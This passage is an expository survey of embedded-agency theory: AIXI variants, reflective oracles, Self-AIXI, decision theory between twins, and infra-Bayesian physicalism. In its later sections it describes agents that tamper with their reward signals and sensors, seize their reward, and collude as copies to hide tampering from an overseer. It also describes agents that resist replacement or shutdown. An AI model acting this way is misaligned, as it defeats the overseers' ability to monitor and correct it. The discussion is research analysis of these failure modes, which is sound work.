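The simplest environment Wyeth and Hutter can think of has two actions, 0 and 1, and gives a reward equal to the action. AIXI learns this whatever actions it takes. If the program that copies the action as the reward has a weight of 1/1,024, AIXI's mixture gives a run of correct rewards of any length a probability of at least 1/1,024. AIXI therefore can't keep giving the correct reward a low probability, because each low prediction would shrink the probability of the whole run, which would eventually fall below 1/1,024.

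Joint AIXI has no such guarantee. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) proves a theorem about sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before and the other bits are arbitrary. "Any child will quickly learn the pattern", they write, but for some of these sequences, the probability that the universal distribution gives to the correct copy falls short of 1 by at least some fixed margin infinitely often. If the arbitrary bits are actions and the copies are rewards, the probability joint AIXI gives to the whole run of correct rewards therefore tends to zero for some series of actions. With a margin of 10%, fifty such steps are enough to push that probability below 1%.

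This takes a very unusual series of actions. If a program could generate the actions, it could also generate the whole history, and Solomonoff's original theorem guarantees that the universal distribution learns any computable sequence. Only an adversary with incomputable knowledge of the distribution could pick actions that defeat it. But joint AIXI would pick its own actions, and its choices don't come from the distribution it predicts with. Wyeth and Hutter therefore can't rule out that it defeats itself, though nobody has shown that it does. They assume the worst case because they can't find any useful guarantee about the actions.

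The learning failure disappears with Solomonoff normalisation, which divides each symbol's probability by the total probability of all the possible next symbols:

$$\hat\xi_U(b\mid x)=\frac{\xi_U(b\mid x)}{\xi_U(0\mid x)+\xi_U(1\mid x)}$$

Suppose joint AIXI gives the correct copy a probability of 0.7 and the wrong copy 0.001, and the remaining 0.299 is semimeasure loss. Normalising raises the correct copy's probability to about 0.999. Lattimore and colleagues prove that this normalised probability tends to 1, whatever the other bits are.

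The proof relies on the fact that a program can check the copying rule. A checker can watch any program that prints the true history so far and then a wrong copy, and cut it off at its first mistake. This turns it into a program that prints one finite string and stops. Such programs have to encode where to stop. By another theorem, their combined weight, as a share of the weight of all programs that print the history, shrinks toward zero as the history grows, so the probability of a wrong copy does too.

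This also holds without normalising, since normalising can only raise the wrong copy's probability. So even in the worst case, joint AIXI doesn't expect the wrong reward. The only remaining error is semimeasure loss, which is usually read as the probability of death. On that reading, joint AIXI would keep expecting to die in an environment that only echoes its actions.

Wyeth and Hutter extend the positive result to every deterministic environment in AIXI's class. With normalisation, joint AIXI's predictions of its percepts become correct in the long run whatever actions it takes, provided the percepts never stop. They doubt that this carries over to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. They have no bound on how long the learning takes. Correctly predicting the percepts that follow its actions also doesn't ensure that an agent tries better actions.

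Another mixture in the same paper has hypotheses that also predict actions, but it adjusts their weights only according to how well they predict percepts. Up to a constant factor, it gives every series of percepts at least as much probability as AIXI's mixture does, so it learns to predict the copied reward.

MIRI's researchers presumed that joint AIXI would fail, and turned to agents with reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that may use the same device. Wyeth now writes that "it seems MIRI had a point about this one". But Wyeth and Hutter's result is narrower than the original complaint, because it proves only that one way of embedding AIXI lacks a guarantee.

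### More places where the goal can go wrong

Better predictions wouldn't protect the goal, because when the agent's machinery is part of the greenhouse, its actions can reach every component that carries or computes its reward. In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) trace this with diagrams showing which parts of the agent and the world influence which. They call an agent partially embedded if its actions can directly affect any of its own parts, as well as the state of the outside world. They identify six parts that such an agent could interfere with.

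| Part | Example in the greenhouse | When changing it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Overwriting the memory cell that holds the latest reward | Whenever the agent maximises the reward it receives |
| Reward function | Rewriting the code so that every state scores the maximum | Whenever the agent maximises the reward it receives |
| Observation | Replacing each sensor reading with "wet" | If the reward depends on observations |
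| Observation function | Rewiring the sensor so that any soil reads "wet" | If the reward depends on observations |
| Belief | Editing the stored belief that the soil is dry | If the reward depends on beliefs |
| Belief update rule | Treating every reading as evidence of wet soil | If the reward depends on beliefs |

Even a perfectly written reward function doesn't prevent tampering, because the agent can change the function's inputs, its output or the function itself. Moving the goal further inside the agent adds more places where the agent can interfere. Hibbard's agent scores its model of the world, so a false sensor reading gains it nothing, but it may be able to edit the memory that holds the model.

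Majha and colleagues tested four of the six parts in AIXIjs, on grids from 7 × 7 to 20 × 20 tiles. The agent knew the whole map except for the location of the reward dispenser. It received a small penalty for moving and a large one for bumping into a wall. They used Aslanides's blue tile, which forges the reward signal, and added versions that rewrite the reward function, make the agent see dispensers all around it, or change the observation function so that every tile appears to hold a dispenser. Agents that planned only a few steps ahead sometimes missed the chance to tamper, but agents with a long enough horizon tampered consistently.

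Like the original demonstration, the experiments show only that a planner will take shortcuts it already knows about. Majha and colleagues give no success rates. They also didn't test the prediction that an agent leaves its observations alone when its reward doesn't depend on them. That would have been a better test of the diagrams, because an agent that tampers with everything would fail it.

They also did not test tampering with beliefs, and they consider it unclear whether an agent that updates by Bayes' rule would have any reason to do it. The answer probably depends on how the agent values the future. An agent that maximises the rewards it will compute from its future beliefs gains by editing those beliefs. A realistic agent, as Everitt and colleagues define it, gains nothing, because it predicts that the soil will stay dry after the edit.

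Majha and colleagues call a partially embedded agent wirehead-vulnerable if it behaves differently from a dualistic agent without access to its own parts. They acknowledge that this definition may count some useful changes as wireheading, such as an agent improving its own sensors.

AIXI's dualism affects some of the six parts more than others. A false reading or a forged reward arrives as a percept, so AIXI can predict it and plan to bring it about. An edit to its beliefs changes what it does next but need not change any percept, and AIXI's action rule assumes that its later actions will follow from correct updating. An AIXI on the greenhouse shelf could therefore plan to take control of its reward, but it has no hypothesis in which water dripping onto its memory changes which actions it chooses.

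## Which variants of AIXI can predict themselves and other agents like them?

AIXI can't be one of its own hypotheses, because each hypothesis is a program and no program computes AIXI's choices. The same problem arises if the hypotheses are given more power. If every program could consult a device that predicts ordinary programs, an agent that planned over these stronger programs would make choices that none of them could compute. To avoid this, the device would have to predict programs that consult it, but it is easy to write such a program that does the opposite of what the device predicts.

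Suppose the greenhouse computer contains a predictor that can predict with certainty which lever any program will pull. A program could run the predictor on itself and then pull the other lever, making any prediction false. This is a diagonal argument, the kind Alan Turing used in 1936 to show that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever finish.

### An oracle that tosses coins

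In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described the reflective oracle, which avoids this problem. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) defines it roughly as follows. Each question to the oracle is whether a program *T*, given input *x*, prints a 1 with probability above a number *p*. For each program and input, there must be a number *q* such that the oracle answers yes whenever *p* is below *q* and no whenever *p* is above *q*. If *p* equals *q*, the oracle may answer at random. If *T* is certain to print either 0 or 1, *q* must be the true probability of a 1.

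Suppose the contrary program asks the oracle whether its probability *q* of printing a 1 is above 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If *q* were above 1/2, the oracle would answer yes and the program would always print 0, so *q* would be 0. If *q* were below 1/2, the program would always print 1, so *q* would be 1. Therefore *q* must be exactly 1/2, which requires the oracle to answer yes half the time. With a threshold of 0.7, the oracle would have to answer yes 30% of the time, so that the program printed a 1 the other 70%.

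Despite this randomness, a program can still estimate *q* closely by asking about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten questions narrow it down to within about a thousandth. But the program can't establish that *q* is exactly 1/2 rather than slightly above or below it, which the contrary program would have to do to succeed.

The oracle also handles programs that may never print an output. If *T* prints a 1 with probability 0.3, prints a 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, *q* can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5. The oracle in effect divides the missing 20% between the two outputs, so a hypothesis completed in this way has no semimeasure loss. However, the definition does not determine how the 20% is divided.

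### Reflective AIXI

In the same year, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used the oracle to build reflective AIXI, which plans like AIXI but whose hypotheses are programs that can consult the oracle. A world that contains this agent can be one of the agent's hypotheses only if a program with the oracle can compute which action the agent takes.

The hard part is ties. With the oracle's help, a program can estimate the value of each lever as precisely as it likes. If left is worth 0.6 and right 0.5, the estimates soon show that left is better. If both are worth exactly 0.55, the program could go on refining its estimates forever without finding out that they are equal. It therefore sets up a second program that prints a 1 with probability

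$$\tfrac12\big[V(\text{left})-V(\text{right})+1\big]$$

and asks the oracle whether this is above 1/2. With values of 0.6 and 0.5, the probability is 0.55, the oracle answers yes, and the agent pulls left. In a tie, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may give either answer, but then either lever will do.

The whole agent is now a program with access to the oracle. If two such agents share a greenhouse with computable rules, the environment each one faces, which includes the other agent, is also such a program. Each agent therefore has its true environment among its hypotheses and gives it positive weight. This property is called a grain of truth, and ordinary AIXI lacks it when it meets a second AIXI.

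### Players who learn about each other

The phrase "grain of truth" comes from game theory. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who play the same game against each other forever and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They proved that these players eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The proof requires each player's initial beliefs to contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give some probability to the strategies the others really use.

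It is hard to find a set of strategies for which this works. Suppose Alice's best strategy isn't on Bob's list of possibilities. If Bob adds it, his beliefs change, so his best strategy may change to one that isn't on Alice's list. When she adds that, her best strategy may change again. The set has to be large enough from the start to contain the best responses to beliefs about which of its strategies the other agent uses.

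Kalai and Lehrer found a small example in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Their example is a set of strategies that each cooperate until a fixed round or until someone defects, and then defect forever. If a player is uncertain which of these strategies the opponent uses, the player's best response is also in the set. But the set is very narrow and works only for a single known game.

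Later theorems suggested that one couldn't do much better. In the game of matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Anyone who has learned to predict a deterministic opponent wins every round, so that opponent isn't playing well. John Nachbar proved that, in many games, no set of strategies that meets some natural conditions can let players both learn to predict their opponents and respond well to them. One of these conditions is that every random strategy in the set has a deterministic stand-in. The set of all strategies computable with a reflective oracle fails this condition, because it contains random strategies that no deterministic member can imitate.

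Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proposed this set in 2016 as the answer to the grain of truth problem. Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, found that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved the result for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, and proved it. If the players know the rules of a computable repeated game and each plans optimally under a prior over the whole set, their play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up choosing heads and tails with equal probability.

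That is surprising, because a player who maximises expected reward has no reason to randomise unless both sides of the coin have exactly the same value. The players' priors include programs that stop producing output, and the oracle can divide the missing probability so that the two values are equal. Dean Foster and Peyton Young had shown that adding a small random amount to every payoff prevents convergence, because exact ties then almost never happen. Their theorem allows arbitrary real-number payoffs, which no program could compute, so it doesn't contradict the new one. Still, the new result may be fragile in practice because it depends on exact ties.

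A second theorem covers players who don't know the rules of the game or even that other players exist. These players use Thompson sampling, because a player that only maximised expected reward might have a prior that keeps it from experimenting. In any computable game, the probability that a player's policy is within any given margin of the best response tends to 1. As with any guarantee of asymptotic optimality, "best" means the best that the player can still do, given what has already happened.

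These players are limit-computable, meaning that a program can approximate their strategies with guesses that eventually settle on the right answer. The first proof that reflective oracles exist gave no way to compute one and left open whether any could even be approximated. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that some can. The equilibrium theorem therefore describes what real programs could approach with more and more time, although such a program could never determine how close it had come.

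A bigger worry is that all the agents must share one oracle. Consider a program that prints a 1 if the oracle says it is more likely than not to print a 1, and otherwise prints a 0. One reflective oracle could always answer yes, another could always answer no, and a third could answer by tossing a fair coin, and each would be consistent. Two agents with different oracles could therefore mispredict each other even if both reasoned flawlessly. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify a shared oracle in the real world, though they suggest that members of a common culture or parts of a single mind might come close to having one. The theorems about how agents learn each other's strategies thus assume that the agents already resolve circular questions in the same way.

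### Self-AIXI

Reflective AIXI still plans all its future actions and therefore has no need to predict them. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts them. It keeps one mixture of hypotheses about its environment, ξ, and another about its own policy, ζ. At each step it takes the action

$$a_t:=\arg\max_{a}\,Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t},a),$$

where *Q* is the reward it expects if it takes action *a* now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts.

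Self-AIXI at first improves on its predicted behaviour by only a single step, but it can learn to look further ahead. The improved actions go into its history, so ζ learns to predict them. Improving on that prediction by one more step amounts to planning two steps ahead, then three, and so on. Self-AIXI can therefore replace an enormous search with what it has learned about itself. The game-playing program MuZero similarly trains a network to predict the moves that its own search will pick.

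Self-AIXI can also fail to learn. Wyeth gives the example of an agent that wants to get from one island to another. It swims very well, but once in the water it could choose to sink. Suppose that reaching the other island is worth 1, staying put 0.5 and drowning 0. An agent that plans both steps jumps in and swims. Self-AIXI jumps only if it assigns a probability above 1/2 to swimming once it is in the water. If its prior probability of swimming is 30%, it stays on the beach and never finds out that it would have swum.

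Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's, but their proof assumes a condition that rules out such cases. Wyeth objects that this condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that, for some universal machine and some computable environment, Self-AIXI never comes to act optimally according to its own beliefs about the environment. The same is true of any agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead before relying on its self-model. The problem disappears if the number of steps grows without limit, but this brings back the search.

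Catt and colleagues also assumed that Self-AIXI's real policy is among the policies it considers, but gave no example in which this holds. Reflective oracles provide one, through the same tie-breaking construction as before.

The advantage of this self-doubt is that the agent doesn't assume it will control its later actions. If the cleaning robot that AIXI kept sending back into the radioactive room could predict itself this way, it would learn from its history that it spills the waste on half its visits, and would go to the safe room. The robot would be right to distrust itself, but the swimmer, who makes the same kind of prediction, is wrong and can't discover this without jumping.

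### One prior over whole universes

Self-AIXI updates its beliefs about itself only on its actions and its beliefs about the world only on its percepts. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* have a single prior over universes, where a universe is a program that produces both the agent's actions and its percepts. Joint AIXI also used such a prior, but its hypotheses did not include its own behaviour. The universes in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* can consult an oracle, so they include universes that contain the agent itself.

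To evaluate an action, the agent predicts the next percept with

$$\rho(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\sum_{\lambda}w(\lambda\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\lambda(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t),$$

where λ is a universe and *w* is its weight. The weights depend on the action *a*<sub>t</sub> as well as on the past, so an action can change what the agent believes about everything else in the universe.

The main convergence theorem applies when the true universe, agent included, has positive prior weight. With probability one, the largest gap between the probability the agent gives to any future event and the true probability then shrinks to zero. If the true universe starts with a weight of 2<sup>−100</sup>, the expected total error over the agent's whole life, in a standard measure, is at most 100 bits. The theorem covers only the future that follows from the actions the agent actually takes.

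The agent can use a reflective oracle or a new device called a reflective universal inductor. The inductor answers queries about the predictions of the mixture ρ, which ranges over programs that may query the inductor themselves. The inductor ignores missing probability, so it doesn't have to divide it up arbitrarily as the reflective oracle does. But all agents that use the inductor must have the same prior, and each can make only a limited number of queries per output bit, which rules out exact planning over an infinite future.

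A single prior matters most when the universe contains similar agents. Suppose it takes 100 bits to describe one agent's program. Describing a different program of the same length for a second agent takes another 100 bits, but specifying that the second agent runs the same program as the first might take only 10. A prior that favours short programs therefore links the agent's beliefs about itself to its beliefs about others, and the paper proves that some such link exists for any universal machine.

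### The prisoner's dilemma between twins

Two identical copies of an agent play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. They can't communicate, and each cares only about its own payoff.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Causal decision theory rates an action by what it causes. The agent's choice has no effect on its twin's, so the probability *p* that the twin cooperates is the same whatever the agent does. Cooperating is worth 2*p*, and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*. Defecting is better by 1 for every *p*. Both twins reason this way, so both defect and get 1.

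An evidential reasoner asks what to expect given each choice. Let *c* be the probability that the twin makes the same choice as the agent. Cooperating is then worth 2*c*, and defecting is worth

$$3(1-c)+c=3-2c .$$

Cooperating is better if *c* is above 3/4. For perfect copies *c* is 1, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1. Both twins therefore cooperate and get 2.

Agents that don't know they are copies of each other can sometimes infer it. In an example from *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, two copies play a repeated game, each caring only about the current round. Each thinks its opponent is either a copy or an unrelated agent drawn from the prior. Cooperating yields 1 more than defecting if the opponent is a copy and 1 less if it is unrelated, so each agent cooperates as soon as it thinks a copy is more likely than not.

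Suppose that the agent starts out 10% sure that its opponent is a copy of itself, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that an unrelated agent has an even chance of defecting in each of the first few rounds. Both agents begin by defecting. A copy was certain to defect, so each round of mutual defection doubles the odds that the opponent is a copy. After four rounds the odds are 16 to 9, so the agent is 64% sure that it faces a copy, and both cooperate from the fifth round on. If the opponent were not a copy and defected in the fifth round, the agent would get 0 instead of the 1 it could have had by defecting, and would know that they were different.

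The twins don't always start cooperating. Some unrelated agents defect in every round, so mutual defection doesn't help a twin distinguish them from a copy of itself. If they make up a fifth of the unrelated agents, the odds that the opponent is a copy never rise above 5 to 9, and the twins defect forever.

The paper argues that simplicity favours a high initial belief in copies, because a universe with two identical agents has about half the description length of one with two different agents. But this compares the copy with only one alternative, and all the alternatives together can have far more weight. If "runs the same program" takes 10 bits and "always defects" takes 5, an opponent that always defects keeps 32 times the weight of a copy, however many rounds of defection the agents play. Whether twins learn to cooperate therefore depends on details of the prior that simplicity alone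 doesn't determine.

An agent of the older kind, which has beliefs only about its environment, can also come to cooperate if one of its hypotheses is that the opponent's move copies its own. If this hypothesis starts with a weight of 10%, it gains weight exactly as the belief in a twin does, and the agent cooperates from the fifth round. However, it cooperates because it falsely believes that its move causes the opponent's. The embedded agent behaves the same way without this false belief, and it has a better reason to take seriously the hypothesis that the opponent is its twin.

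### Equilibria that allow cooperation

Mutual cooperation between twins is not a Nash equilibrium, because either twin could do better by changing strategy if the other's strategy stayed fixed. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defines a subjective embedded equilibrium to cover such cases. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one given its own beliefs, including beliefs about what its action tells it about the others, and what actually happens never contradicts those beliefs. The paper proves that in repeated games its agents come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium, provided each has a grain of truth. If they also share the same mixture ρ, they approach a stricter embedded equilibrium, in which all agents judge a change of action by the same standard.

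The weaker concept rules out very little outside simple repeated games. When agents also have to learn what earns reward, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. For example, two agents with dogmatic priors could stand idle in the greenhouse forever. Predicting everyone's actions accurately doesn't correct such priors, and nobody has yet worked out how to apply Thompson sampling to agents whose beliefs about themselves and the world are linked.

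### Is it wrong to treat one's own choice as evidence?

Critics of evidential reasoning usually object that it favors actions that are evidence of good outcomes, even when those actions don't cause them. For example, if a gene caused both lung cancer and an urge to smoke, but smoking itself were harmless, smokers would still get cancer more often than other people. An evidential reasoner who enjoys smoking might therefore give it up, although quitting would not change the gene. One reply is that people who feel the urge already know they probably have the gene, so they learn nothing more about it from their decision.

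An agent can make this mistake only while it is unsure of its own policy. Joint AIXI, for example, expected 0.83 from the right lever where AIXI expected 0.55, because it took its own pull as evidence that the lever often pays. If the left lever reliably paid 0.7, joint AIXI would therefore pull right. Because of how it plans, it would do this however often the right lever really paid, so its pull is no evidence about the lever and it should expect 0.55. It would soon correct its estimate from the payouts, but a mistake of this kind could be serious if the agent had only one chance.

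A better self-model may distort an agent's estimates for actions it does not expect to take. Wyeth asks what happens if such an agent reads its own source code and becomes almost certain of what it will do. To compare its options, it must still estimate what would happen if it did something else. The calculation never divides by zero, because every finite history has positive probability. But if the agent is almost certain that it will pull the left lever, the hypotheses in which it pulls the right one may mostly be ones in which its hardware is broken. Its estimate for the right lever would then describe a world with broken hardware. How such an agent would behave is an open question.

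Causal reasoning has a problem too, since twins who reason causally get 1 each, while twins who reason evidentially get 2 each. Defenders of causal reasoning answer that each twin would have done better by defecting, whatever the other did. That is true of each twin considered alone, but perfect copies can't produce an outcome in which only one defects, so for them the evidential argument seems stronger. For agents that are merely similar, the answer depends on *c*, and an agent's estimate of *c* is only as good as its prior.

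### Wyeth's case for evidential decisions

Wyeth defends an agent called self-reflective AIXI, which makes evidential decisions using Solomonoff induction over programs with a reflective oracle. It predicts actions and percepts together and takes the action

$$a_t:=\arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma_i r_i\ \Big|\ h_{<t}\,a\Big].$$

Like Self-AIXI, it chooses only the current action and predicts the rest.

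Part of the case for self-reflective AIXI is that the oracle removes joint AIXI's main defect. The agent's behaviour is now among its hypotheses, so the ordinary convergence theorems apply. Like the self-predicting robot, it can also learn that radiation will interfere with its later actions, without the special repair that hardened AIXI needed. It is weaker than hardened AIXI in one respect. If the wiring always swapped the two levers, hardened AIXI could learn to choose right in order to pull left, but self-reflective AIXI would choose left, because it chooses the action it wants to happen and assumes that choosing it will make it happen.

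Wyeth also shows that, with a reflective oracle, the choice between one joint prior and Self-AIXI's two separate priors matters less than it seems, because the two kinds of mixture give any history probabilities that differ by at most a constant factor. An agent with separate priors can come to predict as if it were part of its world, and one with a joint prior can learn that it is outside its world. This is consistent with the prisoner's dilemma example, where the older kind of agent came to cooperate through a false hypothesis about copying. But a constant factor can be very large, and in that example the initial weights decided whether the agents ever cooperated.

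The case for self-reflective AIXI is weakest on self-trust. If the world really leaves the agent in control, it should eventually act as well as AIXI. Wyeth tried to prove that it comes close whenever it is nearly certain that it will keep following its own rule. The proof has a gap, because the agent may undervalue actions it doesn't take, as the swimmer does. Wyeth has marked the theorem as broken and doubts that it is true as stated. The agent's theory of prediction is sound, but there is not yet a proof that it acts well.

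### The reward and the oracle

None of this changes the agents' goals. Most of them still maximise a reward that arrives in their percepts, so a reflective AIXI in the greenhouse has as much reason to seize the gardener's payments as the original. It may also be better at seizing them if the gardener relies on other AI systems, because it can predict those systems.

Cooperation between copies could make matters worse. Suppose the gardener has two copies guard each other and rewards each for reporting the other's tampering. If the payoffs are those in the table, with silence as cooperation and reporting as defection, copies that reason causally report each other, while copies that reason evidentially both stay silent and leave the gardener unaware of the tampering.

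All these agents also need unlimited computation. Wyeth no longer expects the theory of AIXI to explain directly how an agent should use limited computing power, because an agent with AIXI's resources would never need a calculator or a scratchpad. A universe can contain one of these agents only if the universe also has access to an oracle, so a greenhouse that runs on computable physics could not contain one.

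## Which designs drop the boundary between agent and world?

Agents that predict themselves still receive percepts and send actions through fixed channels. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) remove these channels and have the world compute the agent.

### From a separate agent to a string of bits

Orseau and Ring start from two older ideas. Shane Legg measures an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all environments, with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI gets the highest score, but a machine that followed AIXI's definition would compute forever and never act. A program is bounded-optimal, in Stuart Russell's sense, if no other program does better on the same computer, where each program gets a fixed amount of time per step. Orseau and Ring combine the two ideas and let the program rewrite itself, so at each step it outputs an action and the program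 that will run next.

So far, only the agent can change its own code. In the "space-embedded" version, the code and memory are part of the world. The program proposes a successor, and the environment returns the one that will run, which may be the proposal, a version the gardener has upgraded, or one a leaking pot has damaged. The agent no longer needs separate channels for actions and observations, because the environment can read and write its memory directly. But a separate machine with unlimited computing power still runs the code.

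The "space-time-embedded" version removes that machine too. The world computes the agent as it computes everything else, and so determines how much computing time the agent gets. If the world is a Turing machine, the agent is whatever is written on one of its tapes, and the world may overwrite that tape like any other. The value of such an agent is

$$V(\pi_{1:t-1})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{1:t-1})\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

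Here π<sub>t</sub> is the string of bits at step *t*, ρ gives the probabilities of what the world will turn the bits into, *u* is the utility function and γ<sub>t</sub> is the discount factor. Unlike AIXI's action rule, the formula does not maximise over actions. The programmers choose only the initial string π<sub>1</sub>, which should have the highest value among all strings up to the maximum length they are willing to write.

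Suppose *u* counts the cycles in which the greenhouse plants get water, and γ is 0.95. Program A waters them in 90% of cycles but ignores a drip above its computer, which has a 5% chance of ruining the computer in each cycle. Program B waters them in only 70% of cycles because it spends some of its time keeping the computer dry, which cuts the risk to 0.1%. A's expected value is 0.9/(1 − 0.95 · 0.95), or about 9.2, and B's is 0.7/(1 − 0.95 · 0.999), or about 13.7, so the programmers should install B.

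### Who holds the utility function?

Program B might consist only of rules for moving pots and opening valves. Orseau and Ring point out that *u* determines which program is best but need not appear in that program. They illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, where the agent is a square of cells and *u* is 1 as long as a pattern called the agent's "heart" survives. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart. The best starting square is the one whose heart survives longest, whether or not anything in the square represents that aim.

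The goal is therefore in the programmers' calculation. Orseau and Ring conclude that only whoever writes the initial program makes a genuine choice, though the programmers are also part of the world that computes them. A program gains nothing by writing "everything is wet" into its own memory if *u* scores the plants, but if *u* scores the moisture sensor, the best program is one that finds a sponge to keep the sensor wet. The design doesn't make correction any easier either. If the programmers later change their minds, a program chosen for the old *u* may well resist, because futures in which people replace it lower its score in *V*.

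Wyeth and Hutter grant that this model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. AIXI's definition specifies how the agent learns and plans. This model leaves that open, so the best square of cells in the Game of Life might learn to dodge gliders or might simply be a wall. Orseau and Ring expect sophisticated behaviour only if the initial program is allowed to be long enough. They also prove that once the environment contains the agent's code, no agent can eventually do as well as every other agent in all environments, because an environment can check for one agent's code and give that agent a reward of 0 while giving all others 1.

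The complaint seems right if the formula is meant as a guide to design. To use it, programmers would already have to know how each candidate program would fare in the real world, and Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight" into ρ. They consider the missing assumptions an advantage, since the best program will reason about itself exactly as much as is useful, but this helps only someone who can find that program.

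### Beliefs that leave part of the world open

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) introduced a theory with much more structure. Instead of describing its uncertainty with a single probability distribution, as an ordinary Bayesian agent does, an infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of distributions, treats none as more likely than another, and chooses the action with the best worst case. The Choquet integral handles missing probability in a similar way.

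Suppose the agent knows only that the left lever waters the plants with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and that the right lever waters them with probability 0.5. It pulls the right lever, because that lever's worst case of 0.5 is better than the left lever's worst case of 0.4. A Bayesian agent that assigned the left lever a probability of 0.6 would pull the left one.

Kosoy and Appel use sets because an embedded agent is too small to model its whole world. A set can correctly describe one regularity, such as "someone fills the tank every morning", and leave everything else unspecified. The agent can still give its hypotheses ordinary prior weights.

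Kosoy and Appel also object to the form of AIXI's hypotheses. These predict percepts, so a hypothesis based on the laws of physics must include a "bridge rule", which specifies where the agent is in the universe and how physical events become its percepts. Kosoy and Appel think this rule probably takes more bits than the laws of physics. Stating hypotheses in terms of percepts also makes some absurd ones short. "Physics changes once every pixel is black" is a short addition to a program that prints pixels, so AIXI assigns significant probability to the laws of physics changing if it throws a towel over its camera. The same exception would be very long in a description of the universe that gives the camera no special status.

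### Asking which programs the world runs

A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical history of the universe and the results of computations, and it contains no percepts. The agent can be uncertain about computations as well as physical history. For example, it may not know what 7 × 9 is or what its own code would do in some situation.

Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, explains how computations are connected to the physical world. Ogren starts with every possible table of answers to all computations, including wrong answers, and keeps the tables that are compatible with a given physical history. If all the remaining tables give 63 for 7 × 9, the world has run that computation. If some give 16 and others 42, nothing in the world depends on the answer, for example because nobody has typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator or arranged 63 pots in a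 7 by 9 grid.

The "bridge transform" turns a joint belief into a belief about which computations the world runs. Take a program that outputs 0 or 1, and let *p*<sub>0</sub> and *p*<sub>1</sub> be the probabilities of each physical outcome *x* given each output. If the agent is otherwise completely ignorant about the output, then

$$P(\text{the world does not run the program})\le 1-\tfrac12\sum_x|p_0(x)-p_1(x)| .$$

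If a lamp would be lit 90% of the time when the output is 1 and 20% of the time when the output is 0, the sum is 1.4, so the chance that the world doesn't run the program is at most 30%. The transform sets no upper limit on the chance that it does, because any program might be running in some detail of the world the agent hasn't noticed.

The agent finds itself by applying this test to its own source code. The histories on which the world runs that code are the situations the agent is in. The design needs no bridge rule, and a hypothesis may contain several copies of the agent or none. Hypotheses without copies have little influence on the agent's choices, since those choices make no difference there. In effect, the agent can count its own existence as evidence for a theory that explains that existence, such as evolution, whereas AIXI takes its existence for granted.

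To evaluate a policy, the agent assumes that its code follows the policy only on histories whose earlier steps the world has actually run. So the assumption doesn't cover a copy that someone started with false memories.

### Why the goal is about computations

Kosoy and Appel define utility over which computations run and what their results are, because these are the same kind of thing under every hypothesis. A utility function over physical states would face the problem of ontology identification again.

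To build an agent that makes diamonds, the designers would choose a theory of physics, define diamond within it, and write a program that simulates the theory. A history full of diamonds counts as real if the world runs the computations that simulate it, even if the world's fundamental physics is quite different. Kosoy and Appel leave open how to handle theories that involve chance.

A sufficiently detailed simulation of a wet greenhouse runs the computation "the soil is wet", although a wet sponge on the sensor doesn't. Ogren writes that it makes no difference to a physicalist agent whether a person's mind runs in a brain or on a supercomputer, except where this affects which other computations run. The same should be true of plants, so an agent with this goal could satisfy it by simulating a thriving greenhouse on its own computer, which would be a new kind of wireheading for a gardener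 who wants real plants.

### The monotonicity condition

In the 2021 theory, running more programs can never make things worse by the agent's standards. If *A* and *B* are sets of running programs and *U* is the agent's utility, then

$$A\subseteq B\quad\Rightarrow\quad U(A)\le U(B).$$

Kosoy's example is an agent that cares only about its experiences of a red room and a green room. Having both experiences must be at least as good as having only one, and having neither must be the worst case.

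The condition follows from assuming the worst about programs that might be running unnoticed. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, a critical post, describes an agent that can give a child an ice cream by creating and torturing a person. Suppose the torture is worth −5, the ice cream is worth +1, and a second copy of the same experience adds nothing.

| Choice | The same torture already happens elsewhere | It happens nowhere else |
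|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 |
| Torture the person, give the ice cream | −4 | −4 |

The worst case is −5 for doing nothing and −4 for the torture, so the agent chooses the torture. Even if designers give suffering a negative value in the utility function, the agent will act as if they hadn't.

It also follows that destroying everything is the worst possible outcome, and that creating a separate world is never bad on balance. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, nothing is worse than death. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get such an agent to accept being shut down.

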